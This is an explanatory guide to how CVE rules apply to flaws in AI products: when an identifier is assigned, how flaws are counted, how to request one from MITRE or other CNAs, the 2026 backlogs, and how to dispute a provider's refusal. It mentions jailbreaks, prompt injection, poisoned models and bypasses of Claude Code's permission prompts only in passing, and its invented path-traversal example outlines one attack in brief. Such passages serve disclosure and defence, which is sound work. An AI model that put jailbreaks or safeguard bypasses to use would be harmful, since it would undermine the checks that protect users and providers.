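**Products that someone has made malicious (4.1.8).** CNAs must not count general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, so a ransomware program doesn't get a CVE ID for being ransomware. They may count malicious changes to a legitimate product, such as a backdoor hidden in one release of a file-compression library, but the rule allows this without recommending it. A poisoned model would come under the same rule.

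**Changes over time (4.1.13).** A product can become vulnerable without being changed. Faster computers have made old encryption methods breakable, and sending data unencrypted, once normal, is now widely seen as a flaw. CNAs may treat such changes as creating new vulnerabilities, or even new types of vulnerability. They can therefore count something they previously declined to count, even if the earlier decision was right at the time.

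### When a vulnerability gets an ID

After recognising a vulnerability, a CNA must decide whether to assign an ID. Under rule 4.2.2.1, it should do so if it has reasonable evidence that the vulnerability exists, if somebody has disclosed the vulnerability publicly or is expected to, and if the vulnerability is within the CNA's scope. These conditions exclude, for example, a flaw in a video player that is only rumoured, or a proven flaw that everyone involved means to keep secret.

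Two of these conditions are backed by mandatory rules. CNAs must not assign IDs outside their scope. They also must not assign an ID to a flaw they don't intend to disclose, unless it is already public or they expect it to become public. If a CNA assigns an ID and nobody discloses the flaw, the CNA must reject the ID. The program exists to help people discuss the same flaw, and an ID doesn't help with that if the flaw is never disclosed.

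Under a separate rule, CNAs SHOULD disclose a vulnerability and assign it an ID if it could cause significant harm, or if people other than the CNA or supplier need to act or assess their risk. In its 2024 notice about the rewritten rules, the CVE Program advised CNAs to lean towards assigning an ID for a sufficiently harmful flaw that might become public, even if customers didn't need to do anything. It added that the CNA "still gets to decide" what significant harm means.

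Under rule 4.2.10, CNAs should not assign IDs for products that "are not and were never publicly available". A payroll program that a bank built for its own use therefore doesn't qualify, but a product withdrawn from sale still can. The earlier edition of the rules defined a publicly available product as one that anyone can buy or legitimately access. That definition covers a chatbot open to anyone who signs up, but not a model used only inside the company that developed it. It is less clear whether it covers a model offered only to a few chosen customers.

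CNAs should assign IDs to vulnerabilities rather than to fixes, whether or not a fix exists (rule 4.2.7). Low severity isn't a reason to withhold an ID either. Under the CVE Program's requirements for the frontier AI pilot, any public disclosure that meets the assignment criteria should get an ID regardless of severity.

### Technology neutrality

Rule 4.2.3, the only one of the rules that mentions AI, prohibits CNAs from considering the type of technology "as the sole basis for determining assignment". Its examples include cloud services, artificial intelligence and machine learning. A CNA therefore can't refuse or grant an ID solely because the flaw is in an AI model or system.

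The rule doesn't make every AI flaw a vulnerability. A provider may still decide that a report describes no security impact, or that the evidence is too thin, because those reasons would apply to any software. The word "sole" also allows technology to be one consideration among several. The rule is in the part on assigning IDs, which CNAs apply after deciding that a vulnerability exists, so it doesn't guide that earlier decision. Still, it would be odd for a CNA to reject all AI flaws at the first step when it couldn't do so at the second. The program also told CNAs in a 2024 notice that "nothing is automatically out of bounds", including AI, which supports a broad reading. It is harder to judge whether a CNA may refuse to assign IDs to one kind of flaw, as opposed to flaws in AI products generally.

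The neutral rule changed how CNAs treat hosted services. Under the earlier edition, a CNA could assign an ID to a flaw in its own hosted service only if customers or other organisations had to take action, and it could not assign IDs to flaws in other companies' hosted services at all. The Board replaced those restrictions in 2024, and CNAs had until 8 August that year to comply. Under the old rules, only the provider could have assigned IDs to most flaws in commercial chatbots.

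### How many IDs

The other decision is how to count vulnerabilities, which was already a problem with the NFS probes in 1999. The program once counted partly by type of vulnerability. The CVE Program (2016) circulated a proposal to count independently fixable flaws instead, and independent fixability is now the main test. The earlier edition of the rules defines a flaw as independently fixable if it can be fixed without fixing any other reported flaw.

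| Situation | Example | IDs | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each flaw can be fixed without the other (4.2.11) | A photo app has a login bug and an unrelated bug in album sharing | Two | SHOULD |
| The CNA can't tell whether they are independently fixable (4.2.12) | A video player crashes on two odd files, perhaps for the same reason | One | SHOULD |
| Several products share the vulnerable code (4.2.13) | Three browsers contain the same faulty image library | One, shared by all three | MUST |
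| Products have the same flaw in separate code (4.2.13) | Two companies write their own zip-file readers and make the same mistake | Two | SHOULD |
| Products use another product's function unsafely, though a safe way exists (4.2.14) | Two apps call a file-opening function without its safety option | One for each app | MUST |
| No safe way to use the function or specification exists (4.2.14) | Every program that follows a certain login standard reveals the password | One, for the standard's flaw | MUST |
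| Flaws are fully interdependent (4.2.15) | A program miscalculates a size and, only because of that, writes past the end of its memory | One | MUST |

If a CNA doesn't know whether two flaws in one product can be fixed independently, it should assign one ID. But it should assign separate IDs if it doesn't know whether two products share the vulnerable code, or whether another product's function can be used safely.

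CIRCL's *CVE-2012-1431* (2012) covers, under one ID, ten antivirus and security products that could miss malware in a Linux program file if the characters "JFIF", which normally mark a JPEG image, appeared at a certain place. The record includes a note that the ID might be split later if more information showed that the errors were separate. Under the current rule, a CNA unsure whether the errors were separate should start with separate IDs, possibly ten.

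Some of the counting rules have weakened. The earlier edition forbade CNAs from giving one ID to several independently fixable flaws, while the current rule only recommends separate IDs. The CNA that was grouping flaws into one record in summer 2026 was therefore only going against a recommendation, which may be partly why the Board discussed adding explanations to the records.

CNAs have even more discretion over incomplete fixes. If a fix removes only part of the danger, the CNA may call the remainder a new vulnerability and may give it a new ID or keep the old one (rule 4.2.8), so two careful CNAs could count the same series of partial fixes differently. But a CNA must not count an update to a faulty library inside a product as a new vulnerability in that product. The product's advisory should cite the library's existing ID.

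The CVE rules use independent fixability to count vulnerabilities, not to decide whether a flaw qualifies as one. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's checklist, however, uses the phrase as an entry requirement, meaning that a change in the affected product itself could repair the flaw. Under the CVE rules, a flaw that nobody yet knows how to fix can still be a vulnerability and have an ID, which matters for models whose providers can reduce a bad behaviour but not remove it. Deciding what counts as one flaw across a model's many versions and copies is a separate problem.

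### When a CNA can't decide

CNAs use their own judgment on most of the difficult points, including what counts as reasonable evidence, whether something has violated an implicit policy, and what "independently fixable" means in a given case. When a decision is unusual, they should consult others, such as other CNAs, their Root or someone who knows the flaw. They should also explain complicated decisions, for example in the record's description.

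If a CNA has made a reasonable effort in good faith and still can't reach a clear decision, it should assign an ID (rule 4.4.3). The stated purpose is to let people identify and discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. This favours reporters of novel flaws, but only when the CNA is undecided. The rule doesn't apply when a provider is confident that a report describes no vulnerability, even if other experts consider the question unresolved.

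CNAs sometimes disagree about whether an issue is a vulnerability. In one case the Board discussed, a CNA at first didn't regard a reported issue as a vulnerability, but a second CNA disputed this and eventually published the record, according to CVE Program minutes. Some participants pointed out that the decision can be ambiguous when existing guidance doesn't clearly cover a situation.

If a consensus develops around a vulnerability-like issue, the CVE Program must consider whether and how to update its rules and guidance (rule 4.4.4). The rule sets no deadline and no test for when a consensus exists. There was little sign of consensus on AI flaws in January 2025, when the program's minutes reported "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey that asked members of its AI working group which cases they would assign CVE identifiers (CVE Program, 2025).

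By that October, the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release AI products, covering prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. It stressed that most problems arise in the applications built on models rather than in the models. The CVE Program's minutes record a discussion of the need for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

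## Requesting an identifier when the provider is not a CNA

Many AI products come from start-ups, university groups and volunteers who have never joined the CVE Program, but flaws in these products can still get CVE IDs. Preferably, the provider requests an ID from MITRE's CNA of last resort, which covers products that no other CNA covers. If the provider refuses or doesn't answer, whoever found the flaw can request the ID from MITRE or from another CNA whose scope allows it.

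### The steps in order

The CVE Program's archived *Researcher Reservation Guidelines* puts MITRE last in the sequence for requesting an identifier. Together with the current rules, it gives the following order.

1. Search the List of Partners for the provider and for whoever makes the faulty part. If the flaw in a start-up's chatbot comes from NVIDIA code inside it, for instance, the request goes to NVIDIA first. (If a CNA with the first claim declines, the reporter needs a Root or a dispute.)
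2. Read the product's security policy, which is often a file called SECURITY.md in the code repository. It may give a private address for reports or name a CNA that handles the project's IDs.
3. Report the flaw privately to the provider, with the affected versions and enough detail to reproduce it.
4. Ask whether the provider will request the ID itself.
5. If it won't, or if nobody answers, look for a research or coordination CNA with a suitable scope, or send the request to MITRE.

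It's best to ask one CNA at a time, since a second may send the requester back to the first. A requester who gives up on one CNA and tries another should therefore mention the earlier request and pass on any reply.

Requests about industrial control systems, medical devices and products of the US civilian government go to CISA's side of the hierarchy instead of MITRE's, according to Red Hat (2025), which runs a CNA of last resort for its own part of the program. An archived CVE Program contact page also sends industrial and medical flaws to CISA. The division depends on the product rather than on who uses it. For example, a flaw in software sold as a medical device for reading X-rays would go to CISA, but a flaw in a general-purpose chatbot that a hospital has bought would go to MITRE. MITRE's CNA of last resort doesn't handle requests that belong to CISA's side, so sending one there wastes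 time.

### What MITRE asks for

MITRE requires anyone requesting an ID to identify what the flaw affects, say what kind of flaw it is, and express a good-faith belief that it is unique and valid under the CNA rules. Searching the CVE List for the product's name is a sensible check on uniqueness.

MITRE released a new request form in May 2026. The older form still works, and the CVE Program sees requests from either. To use the new form, the requester logs in with Google and reserves a tracking number that starts with "CAN". This is not a CVE ID, and MITRE asks people not to use it publicly. The requester then fills in at least six fields: the type of problem, the vendor or project, the product name, the version, a description and a reference URL. Leaving any of them out may delay the request. A CVSS severity score is optional but helpful. MITRE tells requesters to look for a CVE ID on the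 same page "in the coming days".

MITRE gives priority to a provider's requests about its own products if the provider has proved that it owns its website's domain. Under MITRE's *Domain Verification Form*, the provider does this once, by adding a code from MITRE to the domain's public settings within 24 hours. The public record then shows that MITRE assigned the ID on the provider's behalf. A finder who has persuaded a small AI company to request an ID could mention this option.

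When an outsider finds a flaw, MITRE leaves all coordination to the finder and the provider, which lets it handle more ID requests. MITRE may not notify the provider, so a reporter who writes only to MITRE may leave the provider unaware of the flaw. MITRE sometimes helps with smaller matters, such as how many IDs a group of flaws needs. If anyone involved reveals the flaw earlier than planned, MITRE may publish the record to help defenders.

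MITRE can assign an ID while a flaw is still private, and finders sometimes pass the ID to the supplier before anyone publishes. However, under rule 5.3.1, a public reference must appear before the CVE record or at the same time, and the record can't be the only initial disclosure of the flaw.

The rule makes sense because a record relies on other material for its evidence. Without a reference, readers would have to trust an unfamiliar finder's summary and might have nowhere to look for a workaround. MITRE also checks, as far as practical, that there is reasonable evidence for the flaw and that its essential details are public.

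The reference must describe the specific flaw and support the information in the CVE record, and it shouldn't require a login. If the provider doesn't answer, the finder will usually have to write the reference, perhaps as a blog post or a message to a public security mailing list.

### Other CNAs that may take the request

Several other CNAs may suit a reporter better than MITRE. The table below draws on GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026), GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* and VulDB's *CVE Numbering Authority*. The table also draws on *How to request CVE numbers?*, a June 2026 thread on the oss-security mailing list in which Rybczynska (2026) offered free IDs through Ygreky, a small CNA, and Freeman (2026) suggested VulnCheck's report form.

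| CNA | Who can ask | What it covers | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Maintainers of projects on GitHub | Flaws in their own projects | About two working days in the past, and one to three weeks for some maintainers in spring 2026 |
| CERT/CC | Finders who need help dealing with suppliers | Flaws that it helps to coordinate | Depends on the coordination |
| VulDB | Anyone who submits a flaw to its database | Flaws that a more suitable CNA hasn't taken on | Record visible within hours of reserving the ID, but no figure for the wait before that |
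| VulnCheck | Finders, through a report form | Flaws it discovers or receives that are outside other CNAs' scopes | No figure |
| Ygreky | Open-source projects | Projects that have no other CNA | No figure |
| HiddenLayer and AISLE | Outsiders should ask first | Other companies' software that no other CNA covers | No figure |
| MITRE | Suppliers and finders | Products that no other CNA covers | "In the coming days", though one project waited two weeks without an answer |

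GitHub's service is convenient for open-source AI tools, but a finder can't use it without a maintainer's help. The finder can report the flaw privately through GitHub if the project has enabled private reporting, as more than 1.7 million repositories have. A maintainer must then draft an advisory and request the ID, which GitHub asks them to do only if they intend to publish the advisory. A finder can't get an ID this way if the maintainers have disappeared.

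CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, is more useful when a supplier is hard to reach or when several suppliers have to act together, as with a flaw in a file format that many model servers read.

VulDB, a commercial vulnerability database, contacts the CNA whose scope covers the vulnerability, if there is one, before handling the request itself. It then reserves an ID, attaches it to an entry in its own database and publishes the entry, so VulDB is a poor first choice for a finder who wants to give the provider more time.

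HiddenLayer and AISLE know AI software well, but unlike VulnCheck's, their published scopes don't mention flaws reported by outsiders. The Frontier AI Researcher pilot doesn't accept reports from outsiders.

### An invented example

Suppose a small company called Quillfern publishes the weights of its language models along with fernserve, a program for running them. Fernserve lets users download a model's licence and other files from a web address. It doesn't check the file name it receives, so a name containing "../" can point outside the model's folder. Anyone who can reach a customer's server can then read other files on it, including the password for the customer's cloud storage. The flaw is in fernserve's code and doesn't depend on what the model learned.

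A researcher finds the flaw on day 1. The List of Partners doesn't include Quillfern, and no other supplier's scope covers fernserve. Fernserve uses another project's web framework. The framework offers a safe way to send files, but Quillfern's programmers didn't use it, so the flaw belongs to fernserve and the researcher doesn't need to contact the framework's CNA.

Fernserve has no security policy, so the researcher emails Quillfern's general address, explains the flaw, asks whether the company will request a CVE ID and gives a publication date 90 days away. Nobody answers. After two weeks the researcher sends a reminder and posts a public request for a security contact, without any details of the flaw. Quillfern still doesn't reply, so on day 35 the researcher fills in MITRE's form.

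| Field | Researcher's entry |
|---|---|
| Type of problem | Path traversal (CWE-22) |
| Vendor or project | Quillfern |
| Product name | fernserve |
| Version | 0.4.0 to 0.6.2 |
| Description | The download address accepts file names containing "../", which lets a user who hasn't logged in read files outside the model's folder |
| Reference | The address where the researcher's advisory will appear |
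| Severity (optional) | CVSS 3.1 score of 7.5, because an attacker needs no login and can read secret files but can't change them |

The advisory isn't public yet, and MITRE's instructions don't explain what to enter as the reference in that case. The advisory's planned address seems the most useful thing to enter.

On day 56 MITRE accepts the request and assigns CVE-1900-20417. The rules reserve IDs beginning with CVE-1900- for examples and tests, so this one will never identify a real flaw. The researcher sends the ID to Quillfern, which might still want to include it in its own advisory.

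On day 91 the researcher publishes an advisory on a public page. It gives the ID, the affected versions and the effect of an attack, and advises users to block the download address until Quillfern fixes the problem. The researcher tells MITRE through its form that the advisory is out, because a CNA should publish the record within 72 hours of learning that someone else has made one of its IDs public.

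MITRE then publishes a record containing the product, the versions, the type of flaw, a description and a link to the advisory. The rules forbid credits in the description, but the researcher's name can go in a separate field. If Quillfern later releases a repaired version, 0.6.3, MITRE should add it to the record. If Quillfern denies that there was ever a flaw, it can dispute the record. MITRE reports that disputes are more common after publication than before, and that they can arise when a supplier had no process for handling security reports.

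If MITRE hadn't answered by day 91, the researcher could have published the advisory anyway and added the ID when it came.

### The queues of 2026

Reporters had good reason to expect delays in 2026. MITRE describes the year as one of "substantial challenges", largely because of AI's new capabilities, but doesn't say how long its queue is. For the second half of the year, it planned to pass through requests from verified suppliers more directly, collect better data in the first request and use more technology to sort claims. Finders may benefit indirectly if queues get shorter, but the more direct route mainly helps providers. This is another reason to ask the provider to make the request.

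At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, Daniel Larson of CISA described similar pressure on CNAs of last resort. They may have to decide with incomplete technical information, and AI tools are finding flaws in components and abandoned projects where it is unclear who should assign the ID. Sometimes the right owner is found later and the record has to be transferred. When requesting an ID for a flaw in an abandoned model-loading library, it therefore helps to name the last known maintainer and list any attempts to reach them.

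Participants in the forum's survey described delays in issuing IDs and, in some cases, at least ten times as many vulnerability reports as before. They also complained of duplicates and of polished reports about flaws that didn't exist.

GitHub's figures suggest that most of the growth comes from valid requests. It received almost 4,000 requests for CVE IDs in May 2026, nearly ten times as many as a year earlier and more than the 2,903 CVEs it published in all of 2025. It continued to assign IDs to 91–94% of requests. But maintainers have usually accepted that a flaw is real before they ask GitHub for an ID, whereas MITRE takes requests from the public and probably gets more invalid ones.

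The whole CVE List also grew quickly. GitHub's account of the spring surge counted more than 30,000 new records for 2026, and Abdullahi put the total above 100,000 in mid-November. If both counts are right, about two-thirds of the November total came after GitHub's count. The total includes records from every CNA, so it doesn't show how long any one queue was.

There don't appear to be any measured waiting times for MITRE's or CISA's queue. The best available evidence is what a few maintainers reported in June 2026:

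- Hauke Mehrtens works on OpenWrt, an open-source operating system for routers, which had received flaw reports from OpenAI among others. In *Publishing security fixes without CVE numbers*, he wrote that GitHub used to take about two working days but had now taken more than a week. An earlier request to MITRE had gone unanswered for two weeks.
- Brabandt (2026) had waited up to three weeks for an ID through GitHub.
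- Bull (2026) asked GitHub staff about the delays and learned that May had been their busiest month ever.

GitHub's account broadly agrees. From mid-April, its processing times for advisories grew to about a week, and then to several weeks for a "meaningful share" of them. None of this gives an average wait, and it's a poor guide to December.

MITRE has acknowledged that 87% of its recent records have inaccurate publication times (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). Until it retires the old system responsible, which it plans to do in 2027, estimates of its delays calculated from the dates in CVE Records may be wrong.

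A fix can be published before the flaw has a CVE ID. Mehrtens complained that waiting for IDs was delaying OpenWrt's fixes by days or weeks, and proposed publishing the fixes first and letting someone add the IDs later. This seems right for most flaws with a finished fix, since attackers may find the flaw while the request is pending. However, scanners and other tools that rely on CVE IDs may miss the flaw until it has one.

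### How useful the record is afterwards

Once MITRE publishes a record, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies it within about an hour, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026). NIST might not add a severity score or a list of affected products, though many companies' tools use these details to decide which flaws matter to them.

Since April 2026, records outside NIST's priority groups have had the label "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". A record for a small developer's model server will probably get this label unless attackers exploit the flaw or the US government uses the software.

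NIST is unlikely to return to covering every record soon, judging by the figures it gave for this decision (NIST, 2026). CVE submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than in the same period of 2025. NIST processed almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. It moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. In August it asked the public how to modernise the database, with replies due by 13 October.

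MITRE may not fill in the missing details either. It prioritizes covering as many flaws as it can over completing each record, because someone who doesn't work on the product needs a lot of time to work out a severity score or the exact type of flaw. It may reconsider leaving these details out if the software turns out to be widely used.

A record for an obscure AI tool may therefore contain little beyond what the requester supplied. In the invented example, a company running fernserve on fifty machines might get no warning from its scanner if the record lacks a product name the scanner recognises. The researcher can reduce this risk by giving exact version numbers, a CWE type and a full CVSS score in the original request.

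After publication, reporters can also email NIST to ask it to add details to a low-priority record, although NIST acts on these requests only "as resources allow". If the tool is available as a package, for example through Python's package index, anyone can propose corrections to the GitHub Advisory Database. GitHub's alerts depend on the package's exact name in the index, so replacing the project's name with the package's can determine whether users are alerted to the flaw.

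## When a provider that is a CNA declines to assign

If the provider is a CNA, it gets the first chance to assign an ID, so a reporter can't start with MITRE. If the provider declines, the reporter's options depend on its reason and on whether the flaw is already public.

### What AI providers decline

OpenAI's November 2025 assignment policy covers technical flaws that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, its data or the software it distributes. It excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", such as jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and policy bypasses. OpenAI asks people to report these through separate channels.

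Many flaws within the policy's scope won't get an ID either:

| Report | Does OpenAI assign an ID? |
|---|---|
| Flaw in software that OpenAI distributes, such as a desktop app | Generally yes, including when users must act |
| Flaw on OpenAI's own servers | Generally no |
| Flaw that nobody can exploit, or that isn't an important security issue | No |
| Misconfiguration, informational finding, or "defence-in-depth" fix that adds a further layer of protection | No |
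| Jailbreak, hallucination or policy bypass | Outside the policy |

Suppose a researcher finds that ChatGPT's website shows one user the names of another user's files. The flaw is exploitable and arguably important, but it is on OpenAI's servers, so it probably won't get a CVE ID. A similar flaw in the desktop app probably would. The policy also covers only flaws found outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes.

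MITRE calls this kind of threshold a "bug bar", meaning that a CNA assigns IDs only to flaws above a certain level of risk. The CVE rules recommend assigning IDs and set no minimum level of risk, but a CNA can depart from that recommendation with a good reason.

Anthropic also keeps jailbreaks out of its ordinary security process. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers technical flaws in its websites and applications, such as a web form that lets an attacker send commands to a database. It excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models and "content issues with model prompts and responses", for which there is a separate email address. The policy dates from February 2025, well before Anthropic became a CNA, and doesn't mention CVE IDs, so its exclusions don't show which flaws Anthropic would refuse to assign IDs to. Reporters can instead look for Anthropic's guidance on assigning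 IDs, which the List of Partners must link to.

### A bounty is a separate decision

A bug bounty's rules determine which reports a company pays for, not which flaws count as vulnerabilities. For example, Anthropic's bounty terms of May 2026 exclude denial-of-service attacks from rewards. If a single malformed message could crash a customer's copy of an Anthropic program, the finder might earn nothing and still have a good claim to a CVE ID. Conversely, Anthropic may pay $100 for a report whose only result is a new warning in the documentation.

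The two systems also count differently. Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities that have the same underlying cause, whereas CVE assignment depends mainly on whether each flaw is independently fixable. A report that Anthropic closes as a duplicate might therefore describe a flaw that deserves its own ID. Anthropic warned in May that this was likely to happen to reports about getting past Claude Code's permission prompts, because it was working on a broader fix. (Claude Code is its programming agent.)

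In its bounty terms, Anthropic does decide that at least one behaviour is not a vulnerability in Claude Code. In one mode, Claude Code can change any file in its working folder without asking, and other software on the machine may then run a changed file. Anthropic holds the user who turned on the mode responsible. The CVE rules support this decision if the mode is well documented, since CNAs should not count an authorised user's well-documented change of settings as a vulnerability.

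Jailbreaks are out of scope for this bounty too, though Anthropic again provides an address for reporting them. "Not eligible" on a bounty platform isn't necessarily a refusal to assign a CVE ID, so anyone whose report earns no reward should ask for one separately, through the company's public contact for CVE requests.

### Flaws in hosted services

Customers can't patch a chatbot that runs only on its provider's servers. OpenAI's reluctance to assign CVE identifiers to flaws in such services resembles the restrictions that the CVE Program dropped in 2024.

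The CVE Program's current rules recommend an ID if a flaw could cause significant harm, or if people outside the provider need to act or assess their risk (rule 4.2.2.2). A flaw can meet either condition even if customers have no patch to install.

Suppose a bug in a hosted chatbot let customers read one another's conversations for nine days in May, until the provider fixed it. A hospital whose staff had pasted patients' notes into the chatbot would have to work out whether anyone else saw them, and perhaps whom to tell, even though it had nothing to update. A CVE ID would let the hospital, its insurer and the provider be sure they were discussing the same flaw. The record could give the dates when the service was vulnerable, since the rules accept dates as well as version numbers.

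The main argument against assigning an ID is that it creates work for security teams, who already have a rapidly growing number of records to deal with. Scanners also can't check for a flaw on somebody else's servers. In *a CVE dispute* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer program curl, argues that every ID creates work for security teams around the world but none for the project that issued it. He was thinking of curl's roughly thirty billion installations, many of which someone may have to update. The argument is weaker for a service that its provider has already repaired. The hospital also couldn't learn from an ID whether its own conversations had leaked. It would need the provider's logs for that.

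The "exclusively-hosted-service" tag reduces the burden, because security teams can use it to separate these records from flaws they need to patch. A CNA must not use the tag if the flaw also affects a product that customers run themselves.

An ID seems most useful when data may already have leaked and least useful when the provider fixed the flaw before anyone exploited it, but often only the provider can tell which happened. Providers can assign IDs to flaws in hosted services, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot assistant that it fixed on its own servers.

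OpenAI's position may also conflict with the technology neutrality rule, which covers cloud services as well as AI. The word "generally" lets OpenAI make exceptions, but a refusal would be hard to defend if the only reason was that the flaw was on a server.

### The right of first refusal

Under the right of first refusal, a request about ChatGPT goes to OpenAI first. If OpenAI doesn't assign an ID, the next step under the rules depends on whether the flaw is public.

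| Is the flaw public? | Provider's response | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | It has already published a policy of not assigning | A Root must decide whether there is a vulnerability |
| Yes | It refuses within 72 hours | A Root must decide |
| Yes | It doesn't answer within 72 hours | A Root must decide |
| No | It finds that no vulnerability exists | The requester must use the dispute procedure |
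| No | It accepts that a vulnerability exists but won't assign an ID | Another CNA may be able to assign without a dispute |
| No | It doesn't answer | The first-refusal rules don't cover this |

If a Root concludes that a vulnerability exists, it must have another CNA assign the ID, and it may also transfer ownership of the record. The provider may then lose control of how the record describes its product.

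OpenAI's exclusion of jailbreaks probably counts as a refusal in advance. Someone who has published a jailbreak would still have to contact OpenAI, but could ask a Root for a decision without waiting 72 hours. The Root might well agree with OpenAI that a jailbreak isn't a vulnerability. OpenAI's policy on server flaws is less definite, so it makes sense to wait for OpenAI's answer about those.

For a private flaw, the provider's exact wording matters a great deal. "This is intended behaviour" means that the provider sees no vulnerability, and the reporter has to dispute that. "We have confirmed the problem but don't issue IDs for server-side issues" means that the provider accepts the vulnerability and declines only to assign an ID. A reporter who gets a vague reply should ask which of the two the provider means. The phrase "AI model safety vulnerabilities" in OpenAI's policy doesn't much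 help someone with a jailbreak, because OpenAI distinguishes these from the "technical security vulnerabilities" to which it assigns CVE IDs.

Since August 2026, nobody has needed to open a dispute when both sides agree that a vulnerability exists. Rule 4.2.1.3 allows the party requesting an ID, "if they are a CNA with appropriate scope", to assign the ID or ask a CNA of last resort to do it. It is unclear whether that condition also applies to asking a CNA of last resort. If it does, a reporter who isn't a CNA can't use either option. If it doesn't, anyone requesting an ID may ask a CNA of last resort.

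The second reading seems more sensible because it would be strange to reserve the request for organisations that can already assign the ID themselves. The rules' list of changes also describes the purpose as avoiding disputes "when parties agree". However, MITRE still describes refusals by CNAs with a bug bar as disputes. A reporter who isn't a CNA could send MITRE the provider's written confirmation of the flaw, cite the rule, and ask MITRE to treat the message as a dispute if it reads the rule differently.

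Another CNA may not be able to help either. VulnCheck's scope, for example, excludes flaws in another CNA's scope, and a flaw in ChatGPT is in OpenAI's scope whether or not OpenAI assigns an ID. The rules don't explicitly say that a refusal leaves the flaw uncovered, though VulnCheck might argue that it does.

The biggest gap in the rules concerns providers that don't respond to a report of a flaw that isn't yet public. The reporter can complain to the CNA's Root about a slow answer, but the 72-hour limit applies only to public flaws. Reporters therefore have a stronger claim once they publish the details, which unfortunately encourages them to publish before the provider has fixed the flaw.

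### Disputing a refusal

Anyone, not just a CNA or a customer, can dispute a CNA's decision about whether a flaw is a vulnerability, its decision about an ID, or the content of a record. CNAs should first try to settle the dispute with the people involved.

The CVE Program (2022) set out the procedure in a separate dispute policy. According to VulDB's *CNA Rules* (2025), version 2.0 replaced that policy on 2 July 2025. The program's newsletter, *CVE Announce* (2025), attributes the revision to complaints that the process was complex and opaque. The steps and deadlines below come from the 2022 version, so a reporter should check them against version 2.0.

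1. The person disputing the decision sends the CNA a written explanation. This should include evidence, such as entries from a bug tracker, the product's security policy or engineering findings.
2. The CNA acknowledges the dispute in writing within three business days.
3. The CNA applies the program's rules and decides within another five business days. It can take longer if it tells everyone involved, but the dispute may go to the Root if the extension exceeds 15 business days.
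4. If the person disagrees with the decision, the Root goes through the same steps, followed by the Top-Level Root.
5. The Council of Roots may take the case after that. Its decision is final. If it declines, the Top-Level Root's decision stands.

If the CNA, a Root and a Top-Level Root each took the full eight business days, the process would last 24 business days, or nearly five weeks. Some CNAs are directly under a Top-Level Root, which removes a step. Google was one of the Roots under MITRE in August 2025, so appeals against the CNAs it oversees went to Google before MITRE. If one of those CNAs were part of Google, the reporter would be appealing to the company that had refused. Reporters can use the CVE Program's general request form for cases that belong to MITRE's Top-Level Root.

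The 2022 policy doesn't fit refusals well. It defines a dispute as a disagreement about a CVE record or the vulnerability behind it, but after a refusal there is no record. The current operational rules explicitly apply the dispute policy to disagreements over "whether and how to assign CVE IDs."

Because the definition of a vulnerability can depend on a security policy, the provider's promises may be the best evidence. If the provider assures customers on its help page that nobody else can open their private projects, a reporter who has opened a stranger's project should quote that page. With a hosted model, the reporter should also record the date, time, output and exact input, because the service may behave differently by the time a Root tests it. Under the 2022 policy, a patch doesn't prove that the bug was a vulnerability.

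#### The "disputed" tag

A reporter who wins an appeal may still get a record tagged "disputed". The 2022 policy allowed a CNA of last resort to publish a record as disputed from the start if people agreed that there was a bug but not that it was a vulnerability. Red Hat, which is a Root as well as a CNA, must document the dispute clearly in the record whenever it assigns an ID after an appeal. CVE Program members that display the record must show both the tag and the explanation.

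A disputed record is a fairly mild setback for an AI provider, because the flaw gets a public CVE ID but readers can also see that there is a disagreement. When the CVE Program's Board discussed permanently disputed records, one suggestion was to let a group with several perspectives make the final decision, while others thought it more valuable to keep showing readers both views.

Disputes over published CVE records are rare. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), CVE Board member Tod Beardsley counted 40,480 records with 2025 IDs. In early January 2026, 120 of these were tagged as disputed, and another 18 had been rejected after a dispute. For 2024 IDs, 105 records were still tagged and 82 had been rejected after a dispute, a much larger share of the disputed records. Beardsley suggests that disputes may be rare because the process is too much trouble, or because most records are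 basically fine. These figures don't show how often people dispute a refusal to assign an ID, because a refusal that stands leaves no record.

### The 72-hour limit and MITRE's queue

Suppose a company called Harrowmere is a CNA for its hosted assistant. A researcher publishes a flaw that lets strangers open users' uploaded files, and asks Harrowmere for an ID at the same time. The table shows a Root's deadline to act in three situations, in hours after publication. In each, the researcher contacts the Root two hours after the refusal takes effect.

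| Event | Harrowmere doesn't answer | Harrowmere refuses after 10 hours | Its policy already rules out an ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher asks Harrowmere for an ID | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal takes effect | 72 | 10 | 0 |
| Root learns of it | 74 | 12 | 2 |
| Root's limit, if it finds a vulnerability | 146 | 84 | 74 |

Even if Harrowmere never replies, the Root's deadline is just over six days after publication. The researcher can shorten the wait by contacting the Root promptly, because the Root's 72 hours start when it learns of the refusal.

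In practice the 72-hour limit is much less firm. Under the rule, a Root that finds a vulnerability must direct another CNA "to assign as quickly as possible and no later than 72 hours" after learning of the refusal. The 72 hours could be the Root's deadline for giving the instruction or the other CNA's deadline for assigning the ID.

MITRE's practice is consistent only with the looser reading. Once its CNA of last resort learns that the supplier won't assign, it treats the dispute as an ordinary request and prioritizes it with all other pending requests. MITRE says the requester is entitled to no more of its resources than someone who reports a flaw in a product without a CNA. Harrowmere's Root could therefore give its instruction at hour 80 and meet the deadline, and the researcher could still wait weeks for an ID.

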